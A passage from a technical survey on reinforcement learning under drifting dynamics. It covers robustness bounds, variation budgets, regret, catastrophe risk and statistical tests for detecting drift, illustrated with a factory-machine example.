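With rewards between 0 and 1, h is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the bound becomes γε/(2(1 − γ)²). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 49.5, against a maximum return of 100. It also holds if the kernel keeps changing, because robustness over a rectangular set already covers changes within the set.

The simulation lemma, a standard result about running one policy in two similar MDPs, gives the same formula. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that it overstates the loss. The usual proof lets another ε/2 of the probability go wrong at every step, even on paths that have already gone wrong. With ε = 0.01, the errors would add up to more than the total probability after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the two distributions still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε/2)^t. With known rewards, the largest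 possible loss is exactly

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

or 33.1 in the example. They construct an MDP that reaches this value. According to the model, the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1 per step. In reality, it has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no exit.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as showing that the standard lemma's dependence on the horizon and the error is "structurally tight". This dependence is tight only in the limit of small errors. The next table compares the bounds with the actual loss for the factory machine at γ = 0.99, where the planner assumes a failure probability of exactly 0.10 at full speed.

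| Distance ε outside the set | Standard bound | Exact worst case for any MDP | Bound using the machine's own h | Actual loss for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 990 | 90.8 | 16.4 | 11.8 |

The loss in the machine example is small because the operator can repair the machine, which makes a working machine worth only 1.66 more than a broken one. A planner can calculate h before deployment, and the bound it gives is far more informative here than either general formula.

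For average reward, the corresponding bound on the loss per step is ε·h/2, where h is the bias span of the worst-case solution. This is half the earlier bound based on the bias span. If the machine's failure probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the bound is 0.167 and the actual drop is 0.119. No such bound exists if the agent can become permanently stuck. In Lobel and Parr's example, the average reward falls from 1 to 0 for any ε above zero, because the agent eventually enters the worthless state.

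### The cost of excessive caution

If the uncertainty set contains the true kernel and extends at most ε away from it, the exact formula also bounds how much return the robust policy loses compared with the best policy for the true kernel. Under any kernel in the set, that best policy's return falls by at most the formula's value. The robust policy has the highest worst-case return, so its worst case is at least as good as the best policy's, and its return under the true kernel can only be equal or higher. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the robust policy therefore loses at most 33.1.

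For a particular system, the loss from an incorrect budget can jump at a threshold. Suppose only the machine's failure probability at full speed can drift from its initial value of 0.10.

| Assumed budget | Robust policy | Guaranteed return | Return if the probability stays at 0.10 | Return if it rises to 0.20 immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Full speed | 80.3 | 83.6 | 71.8 |
| 0.10 | Full speed | 77.3 | 83.6 | 71.8 |
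| 0.11 | Gentle | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| 0.20 | Gentle | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |

The policy changes at a budget of about 0.105. An incorrect budget doesn't affect the policy if it is on the same side of this value as the true budget. If it is on the other side, an underestimate can reduce the return by 5.1, and an overestimate by 6.6.

A larger set does not always produce a more cautious policy. If every row can drift by the same amount, the planner chooses full speed whatever budget it assumes, because gentle running also becomes less reliable in the worst case. Overestimating the budget then does not reduce the reward, but it lowers the guarantee. With a budget of 0.2, the guarantee is 67.2, low enough that an operator might wrongly decide not to run the machine at all.

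### What regret leaves unprotected

A regret bound limits only total regret, so it allows very poor performance for a while. In the earlier example, a bound of 43,100 over a million steps allows 43,100 consecutive steps with no reward when the best policy would earn 1 per step. At one step per minute, that is about 30 days.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter standard for environments that do not drift in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. With high probability, the loss at every step t must stay below a limit that shrinks over time, at best in proportion to 1/√t. They proved that in bandits with finitely many arms, algorithms can meet this standard by permanently eliminating bad actions, while optimistic algorithms can't achieve the best rate.

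Under drift, no learner can guarantee a shrinking limit on its expected loss at each step while enough of the budget remains. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and another has given 0 so far, but the remaining budget allows it to jump to 1 at step t. The learner must choose before it can see whether the jump has happened. If it picks the second arm with probability q, its expected loss is 0.5q without the jump and 0.5(1 − q) with it. One of these is at least 0.25, however large t is.

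Permanently eliminating arms is also dangerous under drift. The elimination rule in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* drops any arm that trails the best by more than twice the assumed budget. If the learner assumes a budget of 0.01 but the true budget is 0.2, an arm dropped for trailing by just over 0.02 could end up almost 0.38 ahead. The learner would then lose that amount at every remaining step.

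Regret bounds for average reward also assume that the agent can leave every state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates why with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

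Such traps can occur even with a small budget. A variation of 1 is enough to make the machine's next breakdown permanent. The diameter is then infinite, so regret bounds that assume a finite diameter no longer apply.

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. Their algorithm performs nearly as well as the mentor, and its average regret and query rate both approach zero. The algorithm relies on knowledge carrying over between similar states, and the theorem applies to a fixed MDP. Drift could make a familiar state dangerous without making it look unfamiliar, so the agent might not ask for help when it needs to.

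Adding up losses also understates the risk of catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If each action carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, counted as a loss of 0.001, the total loss over 10,000 steps is only 10, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 22,000.

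Learning algorithms also take risks by design. If the machine's failure probability at full speed is known only to lie between 0.10 and 0.20, a robust planner runs it gently, while an optimistic learner runs it at full speed. Confidence widening makes the learner even more optimistic.

Rexp3, the restarting bandit algorithm of Besbes and colleagues, never stops experimenting either. In a run of a million steps with two arms and B = 10, it chooses an arm uniformly at random in about 1.8% of steps, so it tries each arm at least about 9,200 times on average, however harmful that arm has proved to be. Overestimating the budget 1,000-fold raises the share of random choices to about 18%. Although overestimating the budget is safer for regret than underestimating it, it can be more dangerous when experiments can cause damage.

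### Equal budgets, unequal harm

The same amount of variation can be harmless or harmful, depending on where it happens. In each row of the next table, the machine's failure probability at full speed changes by 0.1, which uses 0.2 of the budget. The operator keeps using the policy that was best before the change.

| Change in failure probability | Best policy before and after | Average loss per step |
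|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.14 | Full speed, full speed | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Full speed, gentle | 0.055 |
| 0.14 to 0.24 | Full speed, gentle | 0.094 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Gentle, gentle | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.10 | Gentle, full speed | 0.064 |

The costliest change starts close to 0.15, where the two policies tie. The last change is harmful although the machine has improved.

*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) describes a drifting MDP as a smooth path and measures its length, curvature and kinks. Length is the total drift in rewards and transitions, weighted by its possible effect on values. Curvature measures how much the speed of drift changes. A kink occurs where two actions tie and the best action can switch, and its penalty is larger when the actions stay nearly tied for longer. A variation budget limits only a quantity similar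 to length.

Their main theorem bounds the total change in the optimal Q-values by

length/(1 − γ)² + curvature/(1 − γ)³ + kink penalty.

This is only an upper bound, so it does not show that curvature or ties cause harm. The last two terms are unnecessary because the optimal Q-values change continuously even when the best action switches. Integrating the paper's bound on how fast they change gives only the first term. The paper also states that no algorithm can have lower dynamic regret than the three terms imply, up to constants. That doesn't follow from an upper bound, and a solver that always knew the current optimal policy would have no regret.

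Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on a ring of states with a moving peak in the rewards. The peak moves at a steady speed in one version, and starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again in the other. They report larger changes in the Q-values on the second, curved path than on the first when the paths have comparable length. But the transition probabilities defined in the appendix never change, so as described, the test covers only drifting rewards.

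They also derive a condition under which the best action cannot change. If no optimal Q-value moves by more than x, the gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks by at most 2x, so the best action stays the same if the gap was larger than 2x. This condition can be very conservative. For the machine with γ = 0.99 and a failure probability of 0.10, the gap is only 0.069, so the condition covers an L1 drift of up to about 0.0005. The best action changes at a drift of about 0.105, roughly 200 times as much, because drift lowers the values of both actions almost equally.

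Near-ties are a problem mainly for learners. When the failure probability is 0.151, an operator who knows it loses only about 0.001 per step by choosing the wrong policy, but a learner may need a long time to find out which policy is better. In the next table, the gap g between the good arm and the others in the lower-bound construction for bandits varies, again with T = 1,000,000 and B = 10.

| Gap g | Changes the budget allows | Steps needed to find the better arm | Steps between changes | Total loss |
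|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 50,000 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0215 | 464 | 2,154 | 2,154 | 21,500 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

These figures omit constants and the loss from checking for changes the learner cannot see. The loss is greatest at the gap used in the lower-bound proof, because the learner adapts quickly when the gap is larger and loses little from a wrong choice when it is smaller.

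Zhang and colleagues' method, HT-RL, uses estimates of length, curvature and near-ties to adjust a learning algorithm during training. In tests with noisy drift, it obtained higher returns during training than the same algorithms with fixed settings in all 12 combinations of four control tasks and three learners. When HT-RL detects more drift, it lowers the learning rate, so the learner forgets old data more slowly, whereas under the window formula it should forget faster. The baselines did not include sliding windows or restarts, so the experiments do not show which response works better.

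## Can a drift budget be justified before deployment?

An operator rarely has direct evidence for the total drift. The operator usually knows how fast something can change, how far it can move, or how it has behaved so far, and must derive the variation budget from that.

### Four possible grounds

| Ground | What it supports most directly | What it assumes about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A rate | The same mechanism drives all change |
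| Engineering tolerances | A range | Parts stay within specification |
| Past records | An estimate of a rate, range or total | Future conditions resemble recorded ones |
| Expert judgement | A range, or the number and size of changes | The expert's experience covers what lies ahead |

Suppose the bearing in the factory machine is so heavy that its temperature can change by at most 0.5°C per step, and that each degree changes the failure probability by at most 0.002. The failure probability then changes by at most 0.001 per step, which is an L1 rate of 0.002. Over 10,000 steps, this implies a budget of about 20, which grows with the length of the run. The argument relies on the 0.002 per degree, which someone has to measure, and assumes that heat is the only cause of change. A crack in the bearing could raise the failure probability suddenly.

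Lecarpentier and Rachelson argue that their rate limit is realistic for a glider in a changing atmosphere or a vehicle in traffic. Their argument makes some limit plausible but does not give its value. They add that the limit should be set per unit of real time rather than per step, so a planner that acts twice as often should assume half as much change per step.

A tolerance limits how far the kernel can move. If the manufacturer guarantees a failure probability between 0.10 and 0.20, any two permitted kernels are within an L1 distance of 0.2. A robust planner can use this range as its uncertainty set. But the tolerance does not limit the total drift over time, because the probability could cross the range any number of times.

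A known range gives an upper bound on total drift if the direction of change is also known. Wear that only raises the failure probability from 0.10 towards 0.20 uses at most 0.2 of the budget, however long it takes. Each bearing replacement adds at most 0.4, because the probability drops back to 0.10 and then climbs again. With nine replacements, the total is at most 3.8. A budget is probably easiest to justify in this case, since the bound needs only a range and a count of replacements, and engineers often know both.

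Experts are unlikely to have an intuition for a sum of absolute changes in probability. They can more easily say that the supplier changes at most 12 times a year and that no change moves the failure probability by more than 0.05. The probability of no failure moves by the same amount, so each change adds at most 0.1 to the sum, which gives a budget of 12 × 0.1 = 1.2.

### Planning with a declared rate

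Some algorithms take a rate as an input. *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ornik and Topcu, 2019) assumes that no transition probability changes by more than a known ε_t at step t. This limit applies to each probability separately, so it is not an L1 rate. With five possible next states, a limit of 0.01 allows an L1 change of up to 0.04 per step.

Their method finds the sequence of kernels that makes the observed transitions most likely, subject to that limit. Suppose the machine broke down on one full-speed step and kept working on the next one, 20 steps later. With ε = 0, the best estimate of the failure probability is 0.5 throughout. With ε = 0.01, the probability can change by 0.2 between the two observations, and the best estimates are 0.6 and then 0.4. With ε = 0.05 or more, they are 1 and then 0, so the method assigns probability 1 to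 each observed outcome.

Ornik and Topcu proved that letting estimated transition probabilities change by up to ε per step can be useful. If a transition has become certain, a single observation at least 1/ε steps after the previous one is enough to estimate it correctly. But after a gap that long, the method assigns probability 1 to whatever outcome is observed, even the result of a fair coin flip.

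In a simulated patrol task where actions gradually swapped their effects, the method's mean error was 0.03, compared with 0.11 for an estimate that assumed no change. It also kept its advantage when the true drift was twice the declared rate. In a test with periodic drift, it beat a sliding window by 0.06 to 0.14, but that window appears to have covered about 200 steps, while the ρ^(−2/3) rule suggests a few dozen for drift at that rate.

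Ornik and Topcu suggest basing the bound on prior study of the causes of change, such as wind or temperature. Musavi and Ornik (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, say only that the bound "encodes prior knowledge". Their agent observes the system only at selected times, so the estimate allows for the sum of the ε_t between two observations. When planning, the agent carries the same uncertainty forward and can add a bonus for actions whose effects have become uncertain.

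Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Robot Replan?*, use the declared rate to decide when such updates should happen. Their robot can observe its state and compute a new policy only a few times per run. Between updates, it follows its old policy and guesses its position from the most likely transitions. At each step, the algorithm computes a score from up to three terms:

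- the sum of the ε_t since the last update
- the same sum multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards the end of the run
- a term that depends only on the time left.

The robot updates when the score passes a threshold, or when it would otherwise fail to use all its updates.

In eight simulations of a Mars rover with slipping wheels, this rule had lower regret than every other schedule tested. A real quadrotor flying among dense obstacles reached the goal in 11 of 15 layouts with this rule, compared with 10 with a rule that updates after a set amount of drift and 8 with evenly spaced updates. In the main simulations, the planner received the exact kernel at each update, so those simulations tested the timing of updates but not the estimation of the kernel.

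Musavi and colleagues justify the bound by noting that terrain conditions vary slowly along the rover's route. That supports a single rate, but the simulated scheduler received the exact size of the change at every step, ε_t. In seven of the eight settings, the slip probability rose by 0.001 per step in quiet periods and by 0.014 to 0.022 in bursts, so the scheduler could tell from ε_t when each burst occurred. A single rate for the whole run would have to be as high as the fastest burst. The score would then depend only on the time since the last update and the time left, so the operator could work out the whole schedule in advance.

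Musavi and colleagues also tested imperfect bounds with one fixed scheduler configuration. Relative to the best evenly spaced schedule, its regret was 0.73 with exact bounds, 0.80 with bounds inflated by half, and 0.80 with randomly inflated bounds. But multiplying every ε_t by 1.5 preserves the timing of the bursts, and random inflation only partly obscures it. They acknowledge that the rule may lose its advantage if the bounds do not follow the true pattern of drift over time.

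### How a drift bound sets the weights and the size of the set

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the decision with the best worst-case expected result over a set of probability distributions. It resembles a robust MDP with a single step. The set usually comes from data. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2026) shows how to build it when the data come from a drifting distribution.

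They assume one observation from each past period and a known drift profile. The profile states that the distribution from k periods ago lies within a Wasserstein distance θ_k of the next period's distribution. A drift rate ρ gives θ_k = kρ. The set contains every distribution within a radius ε of a weighted average of the past observations. (Here ε is a distance between distributions, not a limit on single probabilities.)

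The weights w_k determine two quantities. The effective sample size, N = 1/Σw_k², is largest when all weights are equal. The average drift, D = Σw_k·θ_k, is smallest when all the weight is on the newest observation. Once the radius is large enough, the probability that the set misses the next distribution is at most

exp(−c·N·(ε − D)²),

where c is a constant. This formula is for the simplest Wasserstein distance, which is also the one RATS uses. The weights that minimise this bound are proportional to ε − θ_k, or zero where that difference is negative.

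If the radius is five times the drift rate ρ, for example, the four newest observations get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their effective sample size is 3.3 and their average drift is 2ρ. The best plain window of three observations has the same average drift, but its effective sample size is only 3.

A drift profile can also use a known range. Suppose a breakdown is coded as 1 and continued operation as 0, and the failure probability changes by at most 0.001 per step but always stays between 0.10 and 0.20. Then θ_k rises to 0.1 over 100 steps and stays there. With a radius of 0.15, even the oldest observations get about a third of the newest one's weight. If only the rate were known, observations 150 or more steps old would get no weight. Small fluctuations that cancel out do not enlarge the profile, although they would soon use up a variation budget.

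The radius has to cover both drift and sampling error. With h recent observations, the drift is about ρh and the sampling error is about 1/√h. Balancing them gives an h of about ρ^(−2/3) and a radius proportional to ρ^(1/3), the same exponents as for the best window and the regret per step under constant drift. Keehan and colleagues note the same match with work by Besbes, Gur and Zeevi on minimising a changing cost function.

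This scaling holds for intermediate drift. When drift is fast, it is best to put all the weight on the newest observation, and the radius grows in proportion to ρ. When drift is very slow and the data have many dimensions, sampling error dominates. In ten dimensions, the bound on the radius there scales roughly as ρ^(1/15), so making the drift 1,000 times slower shrinks the bound by only about a third.

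Keehan and colleagues argue that assuming a known profile is not restrictive, because a user can tune its parameters on past decisions. They tuned them this way in a simulation of a shop that orders several products. They chose the ε and ρ that would have given the lowest cost over the last 30 of 100 periods of demand, then placed an order for the next period. With ten products and fast drift, the cost was about 15% lower than with exponential smoothing, which gives older data geometrically less weight.

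Tuning selects the ρ that led to good orders. That value may not bound the drift, so the coverage guarantee does not carry over. The simulated demand also kept drifting in the same way after the tuning period, so past drift was representative of later drift by design.

### Noise that looks like drift

An operator with records can estimate the variation by splitting the data into windows, estimating the probabilities in each and adding up the changes, but the total will include sampling error. Suppose the data are 40,000 flips of a fair coin that never changes, split into 100 windows of 400. The share of heads in a window typically differs from 0.5 by 0.025, and the shares in two successive windows differ by 0.028 on average. The average L1 change is therefore 0.056, and the 99 changes add up to about 5.6, although the true variation is zero.

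This problem is worse in an MDP because the budget counts the largest change over all states and actions. With 40 state-action pairs that each have two possible outcomes and 400 visits per window, the apparent variation is about 17.

Longer windows reduce the noise but also hide real change. The next table divides the same 40,000 flips into windows of different lengths. The last column leaves out noise and describes a coin whose probability of heads switches between 0.45 and 0.55 every 400 flips, a true variation of 19.8.

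| Flips per window | Apparent variation of a fixed coin | Visible variation of the alternating coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 19.8 |
| 400 | 5.6 | 19.8 |
| 1,600 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0.05 | 0 |

Subtracting the 5.6 expected from noise does not give a reliable estimate of the true variation. The apparent variation of a fixed coin differs by about 0.5 from one record to another, which is more than the whole budget of 0.2 in many of the machine examples. Subtraction also misses slow drift. If the probability of heads rises steadily from 0.45 to 0.55, the true variation is 0.2, but the expected apparent variation changes by less than 0.01 because the noise between windows is much larger than each small step.

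No correction fully solves this problem. Suppose the coin's probability of heads is 0.49 or 0.51, chosen at random for each window. The true variation is about 2, but the typical spread of the window averages rises only from 0.025 to 0.027. Chance alone often produces a difference that large, so a record of this length cannot reliably distinguish a budget of 0 from a budget of 2.

Assuming a shape for the drift, such as a few abrupt changes or a steady trend, can remove much of the noise, but the resulting budget is only as credible as that assumption. Maximising the likelihood cannot be used to choose the bound in Ornik and Topcu's method, because loosening the bound never lowers the maximum likelihood. In the example with two observations, the probability of the data rises from 0.25 with ε = 0 to 0.36 with ε = 0.01, and to 1 with ε = 0.05.

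### From past drift to future drift

Even a perfect measurement would describe only the past. Two environments can be identical until the record ends, after which the kernel stays fixed in one and changes as much as possible at every step in the other. Any record is equally likely in both, so a rule that computes a budget from the record gives both the same budget. Unless that budget is the largest possible variation, it is too low for the second environment. Keehan and colleagues give a simple case in which every past observation is identical and the next one comes from a different distribution.

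The usual reply is that every statistical guarantee needs some assumption linking past and future. For example, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization over Time* (Aigner, Bärmann and colleagues, 2023) assumes that all observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so its ambiguity sets shrink towards that distribution as data arrive. Assuming a fixed distribution amounts to setting the variation budget to zero, so a positive budget is a weaker assumption.

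The reply is correct, but it does not make every budget equally credible. "No change" is a definite hypothesis, while choosing B = 3 requires a reason why the limit is not 30. The budget also has to cover the whole run, including rare events that may not appear in past data.

Records from similar machines can provide one reason to trust a drift budget. Suppose an operator has complete records for 19 similar machines and no reason to think the next one is different. The chance that the next machine's variation exceeds that of all the others is at most 1 in 20. Lowering this risk to 1% requires records from 99 machines. Nineteen years of data from one machine are weaker evidence, because an ageing machine may drift faster every year.

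An operator can also act to make the assumption true, for example by replacing every bearing after a fixed number of hours. A budget based on such a rule depends on people following it and on the bearings wearing as expected. Both are easier to check than a general claim that the future will resemble the past.

### When the policy causes the drift

The regret bounds of Cheung and colleagues require drift to be exogenous, meaning that it does not depend on the policy. If drift does depend on the policy, a budget measured under one policy may not hold under another.

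Suppose each full-speed step raises the machine's failure probability at full speed by 0.00001, while gentle running causes no wear. A year of gentle running with a few brief tests at full speed would show almost no drift. If the budget were set near zero on this evidence, the planner would choose full speed, which is better at first. Running at full speed would then cause drift that exceeds the budget. The failure probability would reach 0.15 after 5,000 full-speed steps, eliminating the advantage, and the variation would reach 0.2 after 10,000.

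The same can happen in a market. Keehan and colleagues mention that competitors adapt over time and that models often treat their actions as exogenous. A year of steady prices is weak evidence of how rivals would respond to an algorithm that keeps trying new prices.

Dynamic regret also loses its meaning when the agent causes the drift. If running the machine fast made it perform worse afterwards at every speed, a learner could ruin it and still have low regret, because the benchmark would be the best policy for the ruined machine.

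When wear depends on use, a modeller should include it in the state. This removes the drift but makes the problem larger. The two-state machine would need up to 10,000 levels of wear. If nothing can reverse the wear, the diameter is also infinite, so the model needs an action that replaces the worn part.

A robust planner needs less justification because its guarantee already covers an adversary that reacts to the agent, provided the transition kernel stays within the uncertainty set whatever the agent does. A machine's tolerance meets this condition if it holds under every permitted use. Records from only one way of using the machine can't show that the condition holds.

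## Can a drift budget be checked during deployment?

Data from a running system can prove that the drift has already exceeded the assumed variation budget B. They can also show that the budget has held so far, but only for lasting changes at states and actions that the agent has tried often. Showing that it will hold in future requires an added assumption linking past and future.

### A one-sided test

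*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes a similar asymmetry for the number of peaks in a probability distribution. A sample can support the claim that the distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because another peak may be too small to detect. Donoho's lower bound is the smallest number of peaks in any distribution consistent with the data.

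The same recipe gives a test for a variation budget:

1. Divide the observations of each state-action pair into successive windows, and compute how often each next state occurred in each window.
2. Put a confidence interval around each of these shares, so that all the intervals together contain the true averages with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Among all sequences of averages that stay inside the intervals, find the one that varies least.
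4. Raise an alarm if even that sequence varies by more than B.

For a pair with two possible next states, step 3 minimises

2·Σ_i |m_{i+1} − m_i| subject to |m_i − p̂_i| ≤ w_i,

where p̂_i is the observed share in window i, w_i is the half-width of its interval, and m_i is a candidate for the true average. Averaging can only shorten a path, so the true averages never vary more than the probabilities themselves. If the drift has stayed within B, the chance of an alarm is therefore at most α. Sampling noise, which inflates a plain sum of observed changes, adds nothing here as long as the intervals contain the true averages.

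The budget counts only the largest change over all state-action pairs at each step, so a total change at one pair that exceeds the budget is enough to prove an overrun. For the same reason, the operator may add up changes at different pairs only if they come from periods that don't overlap.

An operator who checks the test continually also needs intervals that are valid at all times. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that repeating an ordinary fixed-sample test on an endless stream eventually produces a false alarm, even if nothing changes. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derived intervals without this problem. For outcomes coded as 0 or 1, one version has a half-width after n observations of

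0.85·√((log log(2n) + 0.72·log(10.4/α))/n).

With probability at least 1 − α, the interval contains the true average at every n. The probability can change between observations, because the interval covers the average of its values at the times of observation. According to Howard and colleagues, an interval that is valid at every n is less than twice as wide as the usual one.

Suppose the failure probability of the factory machine at full speed switches between 0.10 and 0.20 nine times, a true variation of 1.8. The next table gives the variation the test can prove if each of the ten stable stretches is one window and the windows split an α of 0.05. It assumes the observed shares of failures equal the true probabilities.

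| Full-speed observations per stretch | Half-width of each interval | Variation proved |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.116 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.037 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 1.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1.71 |

This case is favourable because it assumes the operator knows where the stretches begin and end, which would not be true in practice. Even so, with 10,000 observations per stretch and a budget of 1, the alarm would come only after about ten jumps, when the true variation had already reached 2. An operator who wants an earlier warning can set the alarm level below B, but an alarm then proves only that the drift has passed the lower level.

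### Drift that leaves no trace

No similar test can prove that the variation has stayed below B. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example with two arms. One arm succeeds with probability 0.8. The other's success probability is redrawn at every step and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second arm's rewards look exactly like flips of a fair coin, so no amount of data can distinguish it from an arm with a constant success probability of 0.5. The variation is zero if the probability is constant, but about T/2 if it is redrawn at every step.

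A drift budget is hard to check during deployment because each step yields at most one observation of a given state-action pair. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, gives this as the reason the error due to drift cannot be estimated from the data. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, note that this obstacle disappears when there are several samples from each distribution. An operator with a large fleet of machines that drift together would have such samples.

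Invisible redrawing is harmless in itself, because the arm behaves just as a constant one would, but it distorts dynamic regret. The comparator is given each new probability and earns 0.9 per step on average, while the best any agent can do is 0.8. Even an optimal agent therefore has a regret of 0.1 per step forever.

The data can still bound how far the window averages have moved. If ten windows of 10,000 observations all show a failure share of 0.10, the table's interval for each true average is 0.076 to 0.124. This is strong evidence against a lasting rise to 0.20 but weak evidence about the budget, because averages that alternated between the two ends of this range would have a variation of 0.85.

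An assumption about the shape of the drift helps a great deal. If wear can only raise the failure probability, the same data limit the variation between the first and last window averages to 0.095. The absence of an alarm is therefore informative only with such an assumption or a calculation of which changes the test would have detected.

Mazzetto and Upfal show that a learner does not always need an upper bound on drift. Their algorithm compares the average of the latest r observations with that of the latest 2r, and keeps doubling r until the two differ by more than sampling error can explain, which means that substantial drift has occurred. The chosen window gives nearly the same error guarantee as one chosen with knowledge of the drift. The guarantee covers independent observations of a changing distribution, whereas in an MDP the agent's own actions affect which rows it observes.

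### How many observations detection takes

As in the lower bound for bandits, detecting a shift of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, or roughly 400 for a shift of 0.05. If the operator normally runs the machine gently and tries full speed once every 1,000 steps, collecting 400 observations at full speed takes 400,000 steps.

Constants and logarithms raise this figure considerably. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, analyse a general method that starts a new confidence sequence at every observation and raises an alarm when no single value lies inside all of them. Without a change, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. After a change, the expected delay is of order log(1/(αΔ))/Δ², provided that the first sequence was correct up to the change and that at least

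64·log(64/(Δ²α))/Δ²

observations came before it. The next table applies several standards to a rise in the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.15.

| Standard | Full-speed observations | Steps at one observation per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/Δ², without constants | 400 | 400,000 |
| Ideal test that knows both probabilities, delay after the change | 1,130 | 1.1 million |
| Separate intervals from the formula above, before and again after the change | 7,600 each | 7.6 million each |
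| Shekhar and Ramdas's condition, before the change | 614,000 | 614 million |

The second and fourth rows allow one false alarm per million observations on average, and the third allows a 5% chance of ever raising one. The last row gives a condition under which the proof holds for any bounded observations, and the method may well succeed with less. The second row is close to the best possible, but a real operator does not know the new failure probability in advance. The thresholds in MASTER and the probing rate in DARLING raise the requirement further.

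### Slow drift and rare visits

A gradual change is harder to detect than a jump of the same size. Drift becomes detectable once it is about as large as the sampling error, which is the same balance that sets the best window. If a probability moves by d between consecutive observations, detection takes about d^(−2/3) observations, by which time the probability has moved by about d^(1/3).

Suppose the failure probability rises by 0.000001 per step. An operator who observes it at every step can notice the drift after about 10,000 steps, when the probability has moved by 0.01. With one observation per 1,000 steps, the drift between observations, d, is 0.001. The operator then needs 100 observations, or 100,000 steps, to notice the drift, and by then the probability has moved by 0.1. Mazzetto gives a matching limit, showing that in the worst case no algorithm can estimate a distribution over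 k outcomes with an error below the order of (kΔ)^(1/3), where Δ is here the drift per observation, measured as half the L1 distance. For k = 2 and Δ = 0.001, this is about 0.13.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, includes a simulated mechanical fault that worsens over 200 steps. The paper describes the early part of the fault as nearly indistinguishable from normal operation, so detectors that look for single unusual observations miss it. Detectors that accumulate small deviations are more likely to catch the fault as it grows. Farran's monitor, which checks whether a model's predicted probabilities still match outcomes, took much longer to react when drift affected only part of the input space.

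Detection can also become slower the longer a system has been stable. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) studies monitors that place imaginary bets against the hypothesis of no change and raise an alarm when the winnings are large enough. A bet of constant size loses money while nothing changes, and the number of observations needed after a shift to recover the expected loss grows in proportion to the length of the stable period. Regularly starting new tests limits this problem.

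Rare visits are especially troublesome because changes at untried state-action pairs count in full towards the budget. With 10 states and 4 actions, an operator could observe 39 of the 40 pairs perfectly and still be unable to show that B_p is less than 2(T − 1).

The reward that a fixed policy earns depends only on the state-action pairs it visits. An operator who will always run the machine gently can ignore changes in the dynamics at full speed, even if they exceed the drift budget. But those changes can affect a learner's dynamic regret, because the comparator would switch to full speed if it became the better choice. A rarely visited pair can still matter for a fixed policy's reward if its consequences are severe, such as a failed repair that ends production.

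### When probing is unsafe

The direct remedy for rare visits is to try neglected actions on purpose, but some actions are neglected because they are dangerous. With a failure probability of 0.10, collecting the 7,600 full-speed observations in the table would cause about 760 breakdowns, compared with 152 if the machine ran gently for those steps. If one breakdown in 1,000 destroys the machine, the chance of losing it while collecting these observations is about 53%.

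DARLING probes actions at random, without regard to danger. In later work on bandits, Gerogiannis and colleagues shortened the detection delay by letting the algorithm learn which actions to probe. This wastes fewer probes, but the action whose change is most informative may be a dangerous one. If an operator rules out that action, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a test rig, similar machines or a sensor on the bearing. Without such evidence, the budget for that state-action pair remains an assumption.

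### Monitoring harm instead of drift

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm for a deployed machine learning model should respond to a loss of performance rather than to any change in the data, because many changes are harmless. Their test uses labelled data from before deployment to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's original error rate. During deployment, it updates a lower confidence bound on the average error rate so far, and raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the original upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

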